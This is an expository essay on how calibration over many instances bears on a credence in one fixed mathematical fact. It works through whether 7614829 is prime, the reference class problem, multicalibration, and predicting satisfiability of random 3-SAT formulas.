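# Calibration over many instances and credence in one fixed mathematical fact

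## Calibration over many instances and credence in one fact

A forecaster is calibrated when about 70% of the statements they give a probability of 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Meteorologists judge rain forecasts partly by this standard, and it also applies to algorithms that estimate whether a number is prime, whether a logical formula has a solution or whether a program ever stops. In these mathematical cases, each statement is already true or false before anyone makes a forecast. Calibration describes a record over many statements, but a person who consults the algorithm often wants to know about just one. Philosophers of probability have long argued over how to use such a record to assign a probability to a single case. The problem is harder in mathematics because the ordinary laws of probability allow a mathematical statement only a probability of 0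 or 1.

An *instance* is one particular formula, number, program or sentence. A *predictor* is an algorithm, learned from data or written by hand, that takes an instance and returns a probability that it is true (or, for a number, that it has a property such as being prime). A *fixed fact* is the truth value of one named mathematical sentence, which does not depend on chance. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that its holder could use as a betting price.

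### Why probability theory leaves no doubt about a digit of π

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of π and expects most readers to assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible digit. This seems sensible, but it breaks the rules of standard probability theory.

Those rules are Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes as orthodoxy. No probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up. If A implies B, then B can be true either with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and P(B) is at least as large as P(A). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the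 rules of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, and anyone certain that 1+1=2 must be just as certain of the digit. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives its negation probability 1, so the claim has probability 0. The argument works for every sentence that the axioms of arithmetic prove or refute. Only sentences that they leave undecided can have a probability in between, and claims about a digit of π are never undecided, because a finite calculation settles them.

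The statistician Leonard Savage saw that this is odd advice. He remarked that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 essay) begins with this passage.

*Logical uncertainty*, which the theory excludes, is uncertainty, due to limited computation, about what follows from what one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because they did not see the input, which perhaps came from a coin toss. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it, which is the only one of the two cases where thinking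 harder helps.

Probability theory can handle uncertainty about a fact that is already settled. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against their wrist. The coin has landed, so "50%" expresses the observer's ignorance and willingness to bet at even odds. This works because heads and tails are both consistent with everything the observer knows. A wrong value for a digit of π, however, is logically impossible, even though the observer cannot tell which values are wrong. This makes updating a problem, because the probability of A given B is P(A and B) divided by P(B), and if B is a refutable sentence, the divisor is zero.

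### Calibration and the Brier score

Let T(x) be 1 if instance x is true and 0 if it is false, and let p(x) be the predictor's answer. The *instance distribution* D is the probability distribution from which a tester draws instances, and D(x) is the chance of drawing x. The predictor is calibrated under D if, for every answer q that it ever gives,

Pr[ T(x) = 1, given that p(x) = q ] = q, with x drawn from D.

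The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between answers and truth values, that is, the sum over all x of D(x)(p(x) − T(x))². Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

In a small example, D is uniform over the ten odd numbers from 101 to 119, and the question is whether each number is prime. Predictor A always answers 1/2. Predictor B checks whether the number is divisible by 3 or 5, and answers 0 if it is and 5/6 if it isn't.

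| Number | Prime? | A's answer | A's squared error | B's answer | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| 103 | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| 105 | no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 107 | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| 109 | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| 111 | no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 113 | yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| 115 | no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
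| 117 | no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 119 | no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 25/36 |
| Mean | 5 of 10 | | 1/4 | | 1/12 |

Both predictors are perfectly calibrated. B answers 5/6 for six numbers, five of which are prime, and 0 for the other four, none of which is prime. A answers 1/2 every time, and half of the numbers are prime. A's method works for any D and doesn't require looking at any instance. If a fraction b of the instances is true, a predictor that always answers b is calibrated, because its only group of answers is the whole of D, and the frequency of truth in that group is b.

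The Brier score does distinguish A from B, because it adds two quantities. The first is miscalibration, the mean squared gap between each answer and the frequency of truth among the instances that receive it. The second is the mean of r(1 − r), where r is that frequency, and it shrinks as the predictor sorts instances into groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false. Both predictors have zero miscalibration, but the second quantity is 1/4 for A and 6/10 × 5/36 = 1/12 for B. In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) calls success at this sorting informativeness, and compares calibration and informativeness to the truth and boldness that philosophers ask of any scientific theory.

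Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses a more general definition, in which predictions are calibrated on a set of events when they add up to the number of those events that occur. Applying this to each group of equal answers gives the definition above. Calibration gives a user the number of events that will occur, but not which ones. B's six answers of 5/6 add up to five, the number of primes, but they don't distinguish 119, which is 7 × 17, from the primes.

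### How little one instance weighs

In the definition of calibration, x is a variable, and the probability comes entirely from the random draw of x. If we replace x with a particular number, x0, nothing is drawn. The truth value T(x0) is 0 or 1, and so is the frequency of truth in the set that contains only x0. Van Fraassen notes that on a set with a single question, only an answer of 0 or 1 can be perfectly calibrated. We don't hold weather forecasters to that standard. If a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the dry day does not show that her forecast was incorrect. This leaves open what a year of good forecasts, or a million good answers about primes, establishes about x0.

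Calibration over many instances constrains a predictor's answer on one of them, x0, very little. Let D(x) be the probability of instance x, and let T(x) be 1 if x is true and 0 if it is false. For each answer q, the miscalibration is the absolute value of the sum of D(x)(T(x) − q) over the instances that receive q. Total miscalibration is the sum of these values over all q, which is zero for a calibrated predictor. If the predictor's answer on x0 changes from a to b and its other answers stay the same, the sum for a loses the term D(x0)(T(x0) − a) and the sum for b gains the term D(x0)(T(x0) − b). Neither term is larger in absolute value than D(x0), so total miscalibration changes by at most 2D(x0). The Brier score changes by at most D(x0).

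There are nine million seven-digit numbers. If a predictor's answer about one named number, x0, changes from 0.99 to 0.01, its miscalibration under the uniform distribution on these numbers changes by at most about two parts in ten million. A tester who makes 10,000 random draws has about a 0.1% chance of drawing x0, and if the draws miss it, the test records from before and after the change are identical.

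Correcting B's one bad mistake in the table, so that it answers 0 for 119, would make B more accurate but less calibrated. Its Brier score would fall from 1/12 to 1/72. But the numbers that still receive 5/6 would all be prime, so 5/6 would be too low for them, and B's miscalibration would rise from 0 to 1/12.

How much a single instance can affect calibration depends on the measure. Van Fraassen measures distance from perfect calibration by the largest gap in any group of answers, however small the group, so one instance can matter a great deal if no other instance receives the same answer. This measure still does not rule out a wrong answer for x0, because the same answer can always be given to many other instances, and the error then barely changes that group's gap.

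A low Brier score might seem to promise more, because it penalises each error. Suppose the score is at most e. It is a sum of terms none of which is negative, so the term for x0 alone is at most e:

D(x0)(p(x0) − T(x0))² ≤ e, and hence (p(x0) − T(x0))² ≤ e/D(x0).

A squared error never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when D(x0) is greater than e. For B and any of its ten numbers, the bound is (1/12)/(1/10) = 5/6, which is a weak constraint (the actual squared error at 119 is 25/36). For A it is 2.5, which excludes nothing. For a seven-digit number under the uniform distribution, the bound excludes nothing until the Brier score drops below about one in nine million. No better general bound is available, because a predictor that is right everywhere else and completely wrong at x0 has a Brier score of exactly D(x0).

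The bound is even weaker for a calibrated predictor that is unsure. Suppose it answers 0.7 on a group of instances with total weight m. Because 30% of that group is false, the group contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × m = 0.21m to the Brier score. If x0 is in the group, the bound at x0 is therefore at least 0.21m/D(x0), which can be informative only if x0 makes up more than 21% of the group's weight.

A low average limits the total weight of bad answers. Instances on which the predictor is off by 1/2 or more can have a combined weight of at most 4e, so with e = 0.01 they make up at most 4% of D. Someone who draws an instance at random and has not yet looked at it therefore has at most a 4% chance of having drawn one of these. Testing can also support such a claim. Höltgen calculates that if a predictor's answers exceed the truth values by 0.2 on average over a whole population, then at most about a tenth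 of all samples of 200 instances would show an average excess below 0.05, and only about 0.4% of samples of 500. This is good evidence about the population, but in a population of N it bears on each instance only through that instance's 1/N contribution to the average.

### Three views of the single case

One response is that a single fact has no probability. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, sorts theories of probability into "groupist" and "individualist" ones, and observes that the frequency theory, the purest of the groupist kind, apparently does not apply to the first toss of a coin. Hans Reichenbach, a leading frequentist, called single-case probability a "pseudo-concept", as van Fraassen reports, and wanted to replace it with something built from the probabilities of classes. This view accepts the arithmetic above as it stands, but it has trouble explaining why some answers about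 a single fact look better than others. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9. A frequentist can reply that the habit is at fault, since anyone who regularly made such guesses would be wrong about nine times in ten. But that reply already judges a belief about one digit by what happens with others.

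Van Fraassen is a frequentist, but he accepts that people express opinions about single events and asks when those opinions are reasonable. He shows that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if she puts each day into exactly one class and announces the true frequency of rain among the days in that class, as Predictor B does. The reverse inference fails, as his example shows. Suppose I say that the chance of rain is 1/6. You then ask me for the chance of an ace on each of a thousand tosses of a fair die, and I say 1/6 every time. I am probably very well calibrated over the 1,001 questions, but you can't infer from this whether my opinion about the rain was reasonable.

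His remedy is to count only additional questions about things like the original one. Two things are alike if the forecaster gives them the same probabilities in every respect. A set of opinions is then minimally reasonable if some imaginable run of like cases would bring it arbitrarily close to perfect calibration. He proves that opinions pass this test exactly when they obey the probability axioms. The result is elegant but modest for present purposes, since a forecaster who says 1/6 for rain and one who says 1/3 can both pass. I also doubt that it carries over to mathematics as it stands. In the proof he adds imaginary cases and sets their truth values freely, but the other digits of π already have their values. The axioms that the test justifies also give every provable sentence probability 1.

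*Direct inference* is the practice of setting one's credence in a single case equal to a known frequency. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, then, in the absence of better information, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. But Flint also belongs to the classes of dachshunds and small dogs, and Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable frequencies. Choosing this *reference class* can be difficult. Reichenbach's advice also threatens direct inference about a fixed fact, because the narrowest class of all contains only the case in question, and the frequency there is always 0 or 1. The philosopher Henry Kyburg answered by allowing frequencies to be stated as intervals. Someone who has not computed the digit knows only that the frequency in its one-member class lies somewhere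 from 0 to 1, which is too vague to override the precise figure of 1/10 for digits in general.

Dawid explains what could justify the step from a frequency to a probability for a single case. Suppose the order of a series of cases makes no difference to someone's probabilities, a condition called exchangeability. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, that person must expect the frequency to approach some limit and, on learning the limit and nothing else, must adopt it as the probability for each case. The cases can differ, as long as the person has no information that distinguishes them. Learning such information can therefore remove the justification. In Dawid's example, the failure rate among all students is the right probability that a student named Karl will fail an examination, until one learns that Karl is particularly bright. Similarly, 5/6 is a fair credence that 119 is prime for someone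 who has tried dividing it only by 3 and 5, until they try 7 and find that it divides 119.

On the remaining view, a credence is a betting price and doesn't require a population of cases. Dawid describes personal probability as the odds at which a particular person with particular information would bet. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a share that pays $1 if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 10% is a price of 10 cents. One can quote such a price for the twin prime conjecture, even though it is far from obvious what frequency the credence could describe. The standard defence of betting prices is that anyone whose prices break the probability axioms is exposed to a certain loss. But someone who sets a price of 10 cents on a claim about a digit of π also faces a certain loss against an opponent who has computed the digit. The view therefore needs some limit on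 the opponent's computing power. Logical induction, the theory that Garrabrant and colleagues propose, sets this limit by considering only trading strategies that a polynomial-time algorithm can generate. Frequencies still serve as standards for good prices. Among other properties, Garrabrant and colleagues want a reasoner to be calibrated and, separately, to have a credence in a claim that matches the rate at which similar claims are true when it has no other relevant knowledge.

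The disagreement has little practical effect for a person who places thousands of small bets on digits of π, since all three views lead to prices near 10 cents. Höltgen proves that total winnings equal the sum of the expected winnings if predictions are calibrated on every set of bets with the same payoffs, and this result covers such a person. The condition is harder to meet when the stakes vary, because a bet with unique payoffs forms its own set, and calibration on that set requires the prediction to equal the truth value.

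## Is 7614829 prime? Choosing a reference class for one number

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) uses a story about a bet to introduce the idea of a probability for a fixed fact. Two friends are out for a walk when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. One offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself. The other, the bettor, will win $10 if the number is prime and lose $1 if it isn't. Neither friend can test a seven-digit number for primality in their head, and the one offering the bet has almost certainly never seen the car before, so the offer is only a guess. The bettor does some mental arithmetic, estimates a 22% probability that the number is prime, and accepts.

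### The credence after each division

The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every ln N whole numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 7614829, ln N is about 15.85, which gives a starting credence of 1/15.85, or about 6.3%.

The number is odd. Half of all whole numbers are odd, as is every prime except 2, so primes are twice as common among odd numbers and the credence doubles to 12.6%. The digits add up to 37, which is not a multiple of 3, so N isn't either. Two thirds of whole numbers pass this test, along with every prime except 3, so the credence goes up by a factor of 3/2, to 18.9%. The last digit is 9, which rules out 5 as a divisor and raises the credence by a factor of 5/4, to 23.7%. Kosoy's figure is 22% because Kosoy rounds 6.3% down to 6% before multiplying. Multiplying the three factors is legitimate because exactly 8 of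 any 30 consecutive numbers pass all three tests, and 30/8 = 2 × 3/2 × 5/4.

With pencil and paper, the bettor could test more primes. Each prime p that does not divide N multiplies the credence by p/(p − 1). By a theorem of Franz Mertens, the product of these factors for all primes up to x is approximately 1.781 × ln x. For x = 269 this is 9.96, which gives a credence of 62.9%. (Multiplying the 57 factors one by one gives 10.08 and a credence of 63.6%.) The next prime, 271, divides N, since 271 × 28,099 = 7,614,829, so the credence falls to 0.

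| Primes tried | Credence that 7614829 is prime | Squared error on 7614829 | Brier score over numbers of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.3% | 0.004 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 12.6% | 0.016 | 0.055 |
| 2, 3 | 18.9% | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 23.7% | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| all up to 97 | 52.5% | 0.275 | 0.030 |
| all up to 269 | 63.6% | 0.405 | 0.023 |
| all up to 271 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 |

The last column is for a predictor that tries the same primes on every number of about this size. It answers 0 if one of them divides the number, and otherwise gives the credence in the second column. Each extra division improves its average performance. On 7614829, however, each of the first 57 divisions made the answer worse, and the error was a hundred times larger after the 57th than before the first. The bettor would still have made no mistake along the way, because 7614829 is composite but most numbers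 that pass so many divisions are prime.

The multiplication eventually becomes inaccurate. A number with no prime factor up to its square root is certainly prime, but at the square root of N, about 2,760, Mertens' formula gives a probability of only 89%. This is because, among numbers of limited size, divisibility by one large prime is not quite independent of divisibility by another. The error is still small at 269.

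### Whether the bet was good

At 10 to 1, the bettor breaks even with a credence of 1/11, or 9.1%, so knowing that the number is odd is enough to justify the bet. With a credence of 23.7%, the expected gain is 0.237 × $10 − 0.763 × $1, or about $1.60. Someone who took the same bet on 1,000 plates that had passed the same three tests would win about 237 times and finish about $1,600 ahead.

The bettor loses a dollar on this plate, and a computer could have predicted the loss. Knowing the answer before deciding would have spared the bettor a 76% chance of losing $1, so the knowledge was worth at most 76 cents in advance. Few people would do fifty-eight long divisions in the street for that. Savage complained, using the example of a remote digit of π, that probability theory ignores the work of calculating the answer.

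The calculation assumes that the friend has no information about the number. Suppose instead that the friend picked the plate. Anyone with a calculator can multiply 271 by 28,099, and the product will pass every test the bettor is likely to do mentally. Let h be the bettor's credence, after the three tests, that the friend chose a number known to be composite. The credence that N is prime is then (1 − h) × 23.7%, which drops below the break-even point once h exceeds 62%. At 4 to 1, the bettor needs a credence of 20%, so the bet becomes unfavorable once h reaches about 16%.

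About 24% of the numbers that pass the three tests are still prime. But the number on the plate now also belongs to the class of numbers that people show their friends to win money, and perhaps very few of those are prime.

### The reference class problem

Different reference classes can give different probabilities for the same event. Reichenbach in 1949 called this the problem of the reference class, and Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces it back to the Victorian logician John Venn.

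The number on the plate belongs to many reference classes, even if the friend is honest. Of the nine million seven-digit numbers, 586,081 are prime, or 6.5%. Near 7614829 the figure is 6.3%. Among nearby numbers ending in 9 it is 15.8%, and among those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 it is 9.5%. Calibration involves a similar choice. According to *What is calibration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calibration relates probabilities to both the truth and some model of what a percentage of a set of propositions means, such as a distribution over them or a sequence in which they arrive. A predictor calibrated on random seven-digit numbers might not be calibrated on the plates in a particular car park.

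Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that every major interpretation of probability has a version of the reference class problem, which philosophers often treat as a difficulty for frequentists alone. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so its supporters must decide whether the cases are all seven-digit numbers or only the odd ones. Those who understand probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim must specify the evidence, and here the digits on the plate entail the answer. A subjectivist who wants credences to follow known frequencies must choose which frequencies to follow. A subjectivist who accepts any consistent set of credences avoids the choice, but Hájek objects that such a theory doesn't explain why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Hu reports that Hájek thinks general rules, such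 as using the narrowest class with reliable statistics or using one's total evidence, are unlikely to solve the problem.

Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are basic. On this view, N has one probability of being prime given that it is odd and another given that it ends in 9, but none that is independent of any description. Höltgen goes further and denies that the reference class problem is a problem, arguing that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. This answers one version of the problem, which asks for the unique true probability of each event. But the bettor still has to decide whether to accept the bet, and 6.3% and 23.7% lead to opposite decisions.

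### Why the narrowing stops

Anyone who follows Reichenbach's advice to narrow the class soon runs out of data when the cases are people. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, imagine an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No one else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer must allow some differences, and different choices of which to allow give different mortality rates. Training a statistical model automates the grouping, but Roth and Tolbert think it does not avoid the problem, and they cite the finding that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about individuals.

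Another of their examples is the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's variant of a well-known legal puzzle. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Ten of the 1,000 are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he paid is 1% if we treat him as a spectator, 90% as a scout and 67% as a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case of missing data, since nobody else belongs to Alfred's narrowest class. But if the figures are exact, the reader already has enough data to calculate that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both.

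Someone unsure whether to class 7614829, the number on the plate, with numbers that end in 9 or with those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 can use the numbers that do both, 23.7% of which are prime. They can list and test the members of any class, however narrow. The narrowest class contains only 7614829, which is not prime, so its frequency of primes is 0. This follows from the digits on the plate, but the bettor doesn't have time to work it out and uses a broader class. Kosoy describes such uncertainty as complexity-theoretic rather than information-theoretic.

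Where to stop narrowing the reference class therefore depends on who is asking. For the same number, someone doing mental arithmetic stops at a 23.7% probability that it is prime, and someone who has spent half an hour with a pencil at 63.6%. A computer running a primality test gets 0 almost at once.

Wesley Salmon's proposal would remove this dependence by requiring a proper reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it produces parts with different frequencies. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody could verify this with finite data and computation, because the requirement covers every possible division. The requirement is also unhelpful for fixed facts. Any class that contains both primes and composites can be divided into the two, so the only homogeneous classes are those in which the frequency of primes is 0 or 1. To apply Salmon's rule, the bettor would have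 to find out whether the number is prime.

Even so, a number on a plate is one of the easier cases. Its class of similar numbers is fairly natural, and a direct test settles the bet in a known amount of time. Kosoy contrasts it with the claim that there are no odd perfect numbers (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors). No one knows how long settling that claim would take. The continuum hypothesis is harder still. It says that no infinite set is intermediate in size between the whole numbers and the real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Kosoy finds it much less clear that probabilities for such sentences mean anything, and their reference classes are also hard to identify.

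### Two calibrated predictors that disagree

The *short sieve* is a predictor that tests divisibility only by 2, 3 and 5, while the *long sieve* tests by every prime up to 269. Both are very nearly calibrated on numbers of about the size of 7614829. But the short sieve gives 7614829 a 23.7% probability of being prime, and the long sieve gives it 63.6%, so the bettor can't choose between them on calibration alone.

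Roth and Tolbert distinguish the *individual* reference class problem, which concerns one forecast, from the reference class problem *at scale*, which concerns a whole predictor. A predictor is ε-consistent with a class S if its average answer on S differs from the frequency of truth in S by at most ε. By their definition, the problem at scale arises when two predictors are both ε-consistent with every class anyone has thought to check, yet differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of all instances.

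They argue that such a disagreement always exposes an error. The instances on which the predictors differ by more than ε split into those where the first predictor's estimate is higher and those where the second's is higher. At least one of these two sets has a weight of ε/2 or more. On that set, the same predictor is always higher, so their average estimates differ by more than ε. The set has only one true frequency, so at least one predictor's average must be wrong by more than ε/2, and a sample of instances with known answers will show which.

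With ε = 0.2, the two sieves disagree on every number that survives division by 2, 3 and 5, or about 26.7% of the total. The short sieve gives each of these numbers a 23.7% probability of being prime. This is too low for the 9.9% of the total that also survive every prime up to 269, since 63.6% of them are prime, and the long sieve gives them a higher probability. The other 16.7% have a prime factor between 7 and 269 and none is prime, so the short sieve's probability is too high for them.

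One corrects a predictor by adding a constant to its answers on the faulty set so that their average matches the frequency there. If the set has weight μ and the average was off by g, the Brier score falls by g²μ. Since the score can't go below zero, the process must end. For two predictors with Brier scores of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points, ignoring constant factors, are enough to make the two agree to within 0.05 on 95% of instances, with 95% confidence.

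This is a strong result about predictors, because two people with access to the same data need not remain in widespread disagreement, and both end up with Brier scores no worse than before. It helps the bettor much less. Correcting the short sieve reduces its Brier score from 0.048 to 0.023, but it also raises the probability for 7614829 from 23.7% to 63.6%, which is further from the truth. Agreement doesn't imply accuracy either, since two people who both use the short sieve agree about every number. Roth and Tolbert accept that the individual problem remains, and claim only that it does not accumulate across many predictions.

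### How much multicalibration gives one number

Correcting a predictor on one class after another leads to *multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. In Roth and Tolbert's version, a predictor is ε-multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is ε-consistent with all of them at once. The classes may overlap, and some may depend on the predictor itself, such as the class of all instances to which it gives 0.2. Multicalibration can always be achieved by finding a class in the collection on which the predictor is off by more than ε, correcting it there and repeating. The number of corrections is at most of the order of 1/(ε²μ), where μ is the weight of the rarest class. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so the collection can be very large.

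Hu explains why one cannot include every class. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all groups, because for any other predictor some group contains only the individuals it gets wrong. Hu is writing about fairness in risk scores, where many authors hold that a score calibrated within groups means the same for everyone. In one of Hu's examples, an algorithm gives a woman named Emily a score of 8, intended to mean an 80% risk. The algorithm is calibrated within racial groups, within age groups and within every combination of the two. Emily's risk is 80% if we consider her as a white person or as a 20-year-old. Among women with the same score, however, the risk is 67.5%, and among white 20-year-old women with that score it is 70%. Adding sex to the classes may make the algorithm more accurate, but in Hu's view this tells us what Emily's score means only if the classes now include the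 right one for her.

The long sieve has the same weakness. It is approximately multicalibrated for all sizeable classes defined by remainders on division by primes up to 269, yet it gives 7614829 a 63.6% probability of being prime. Suppose we add the class of numbers whose smallest prime factor is 271, which contains about 3,400 of the nine million seven-digit numbers. The long sieve gives all of them 63.6% and none is prime, so the correction lowers them all to 0. This reduces the Brier score by only about 0.00015, but it removes the whole error on 7614829. However, to know that 7614829 belongs to the new class, one has to divide it by 271, and that division shows that it isn't prime without any data on the other numbers in the class.

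Smaller classes constrain a single answer more tightly. In a class of n equally likely numbers, changing the answer for one of them from 0 to 1 moves the average by 1/n. If ε is 0.01 and the predictor was exactly right on average before the change, the average for any class of 100 or more numbers stays within ε even when one answer is completely wrong. Preventing this requires classes with fewer than 100 members. But a class of even 100 seven-digit numbers has a weight of 1 in 90,000, which puts the bound on the number of corrections on the order of 900 million, while dividing 7614829 by every prime up to its square root takes 402 divisions.

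*Outcome indistinguishability*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends the idea further, from averages over classes to tests of any kind. Roth and Tolbert describe it as a generalisation of multicalibration. Someone draws an instance x from D and gives it to a test with a label attached. The label is either the true answer T(x) or the result of tossing a coin that lands on "true" with probability p(x), the predictor's own answer. The predictor passes if no test in a chosen collection accepts real and simulated labels at rates that differ by more than ε. Limiting the collection to tests that run quickly makes the standard achievable. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives computational efficiency and robustness as reasons to rethink the classic definition of calibration.

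For primes, this standard can be very demanding. Suppose the test checks whether x is prime and accepts a label exactly when it is correct. It then accepts every true label and rejects a simulated one with probability |p(x) − T(x)|. The long sieve fails by a clear margin because about 4.6% of its simulated labels are wrong. To pass, a predictor must keep its average error at ε or below, which for small ε means answering close to 0 or 1 on almost every number. But the guarantee is still an average over D, so, like a low Brier score, it allows any prediction for a single seven-digit number unless ε is tiny. Running this test also requires a method of deciding whether a number is prime, and the bettor could apply that method directly to 7614829.

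## Predicting whether one 3-SAT formula is satisfiable

Anyone with a computer can replace a 63.6% credence about a seven-digit number with certainty almost instantly, but nobody has found a test for 3-SAT that is always fast. A random formula with only 600 variables can take a good solver hours, so a person may have only a quick prediction when they need an answer.

The variables in a 3-SAT formula are either true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one assignment of truth values makes every clause true. For example, (x₁ or not-x₂ or x₄) and (not-x₁ or not-x₃ or x₄) is satisfiable because both clauses are true whenever x₄ is true. Checking an assignment only requires reading through the clauses, but finding one that satisfies the formula can be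 much harder, since v variables have 2^v assignments. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

### The threshold near 4.27 clauses per variable

To generate a random formula, one picks three variables for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2. Formulas with few clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable, and formulas with many almost never are. The transition becomes sharper as the number of variables grows. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold for very large formulas at 4.267 clauses per variable. About half of random formulas with 100 variables and 429 clauses are satisfiable, according to an equation that James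 Crawford and Larry Auton fitted to experiments in 1996.

At 4.29 clauses per variable, the average number of satisfying assignments is a poor predictor of whether a single formula is satisfiable. A given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so random formulas with 100 variables and 429 clauses have about 170,000 satisfying assignments on average (2^100 × (7/8)^429), even though half of these formulas have none.

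A formula's ratio of clauses to variables helps predict whether it is satisfiable. In *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems*, Leyton-Brown, Hoos and Hutter tested a rule that predicts "satisfiable" when the ratio is below 4.26 and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. On formulas with ratios from 3.26 to 5.26, the rule was right 96% of the time, and a classifier with many more features was right 98% of the time. When every formula had a ratio of 4.26, the rule was useless and the classifier was right 86% of the time. A formula with a ratio of 4.26 could appear in either test, so the accuracy a user would quote for it depends on which other formulas the tester included.

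### Two features and a three-leaf tree

The 86% figure relied partly on features from short solver runs, which can determine whether a small formula is satisfiable. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, removed those features to test whether prediction would still work and whether it would get worse as formulas grew. They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, with about half satisfiable at each size. At 600 variables, their solver took a median of ten hours per formula.

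The predictor used 61 quick-to-compute features of each formula, such as its size, the pattern of variables shared between clauses, and the balance of plain and negated literals. It was a collection of 99 decision trees that voted on whether the formula was satisfiable. Its accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% across formula sizes, with little sign of a decline at larger sizes.

Two features provided most of the predictive accuracy. One measures how unevenly each variable's occurrences are split between plain and negated form. Imbalance plausibly favours satisfiability, because setting a variable to its more common sign makes most of its clauses true. The other comes from solving a relaxed problem in which variables can take any value between 0 and 1. It measures how much the distance from each variable's value to the nearest whole number varies across the formula. Xu and colleagues then built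 a single tree from these two features, using only formulas with 100 variables.

| Leaf | Condition | Tree's answer | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | distances vary more than average | satisfiable | 60–70% |
| B | distances vary less, signs unbalanced | satisfiable | about 50% |
| C | distances vary less, signs roughly balanced | unsatisfiable | 70–80% |

The tree was right more than 65% of the time at every size up to 600 variables. Xu and colleagues conjectured that its accuracy stays above some fixed figure greater than 50% however large the formulas become. This would be remarkable, since the tree needs only polynomial time, while every known solver becomes impractically slow as the formulas grow.

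Suppose the generator produces a 600-variable formula that falls into leaf C, where about 75% of formulas are unsatisfiable. Someone who has computed only the two features can reasonably adopt a credence of 75% that it is unsatisfiable, and could risk up to $3 to win $1 on it. They have no information that distinguishes this formula from others in the leaf, which is the condition Dawid gives for using a frequency in a single case. The tree's overall accuracy would be the wrong figure. In leaf B, for example, the tree's answer is no more accurate than a coin toss, although the tree as a whole is right about two thirds of the time.

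The other 59 features could change this credence. Xu and colleagues found that their 99 trees were almost always right when nearly all of them agreed, and no better than chance when they split about evenly. Someone who has run all the trees might therefore be justified in holding quite different credences for two formulas in leaf C.

The 75% also depends on where the formula came from. Before applying the tree to a formula of a new size, Leyton-Brown and his co-authors generate many random formulas of that size and rescale the features against them, so "more than average" means more than the average random formula. If the formula came from a circuit design, the tree would still return an answer, but the 75% would not apply to that answer.

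Even for random formulas, the test results don't limit how large the error can be on one specific formula, because the generator has less than a 1 in 10^14,000 chance of producing any particular formula with 600 variables and 2,556 clauses.

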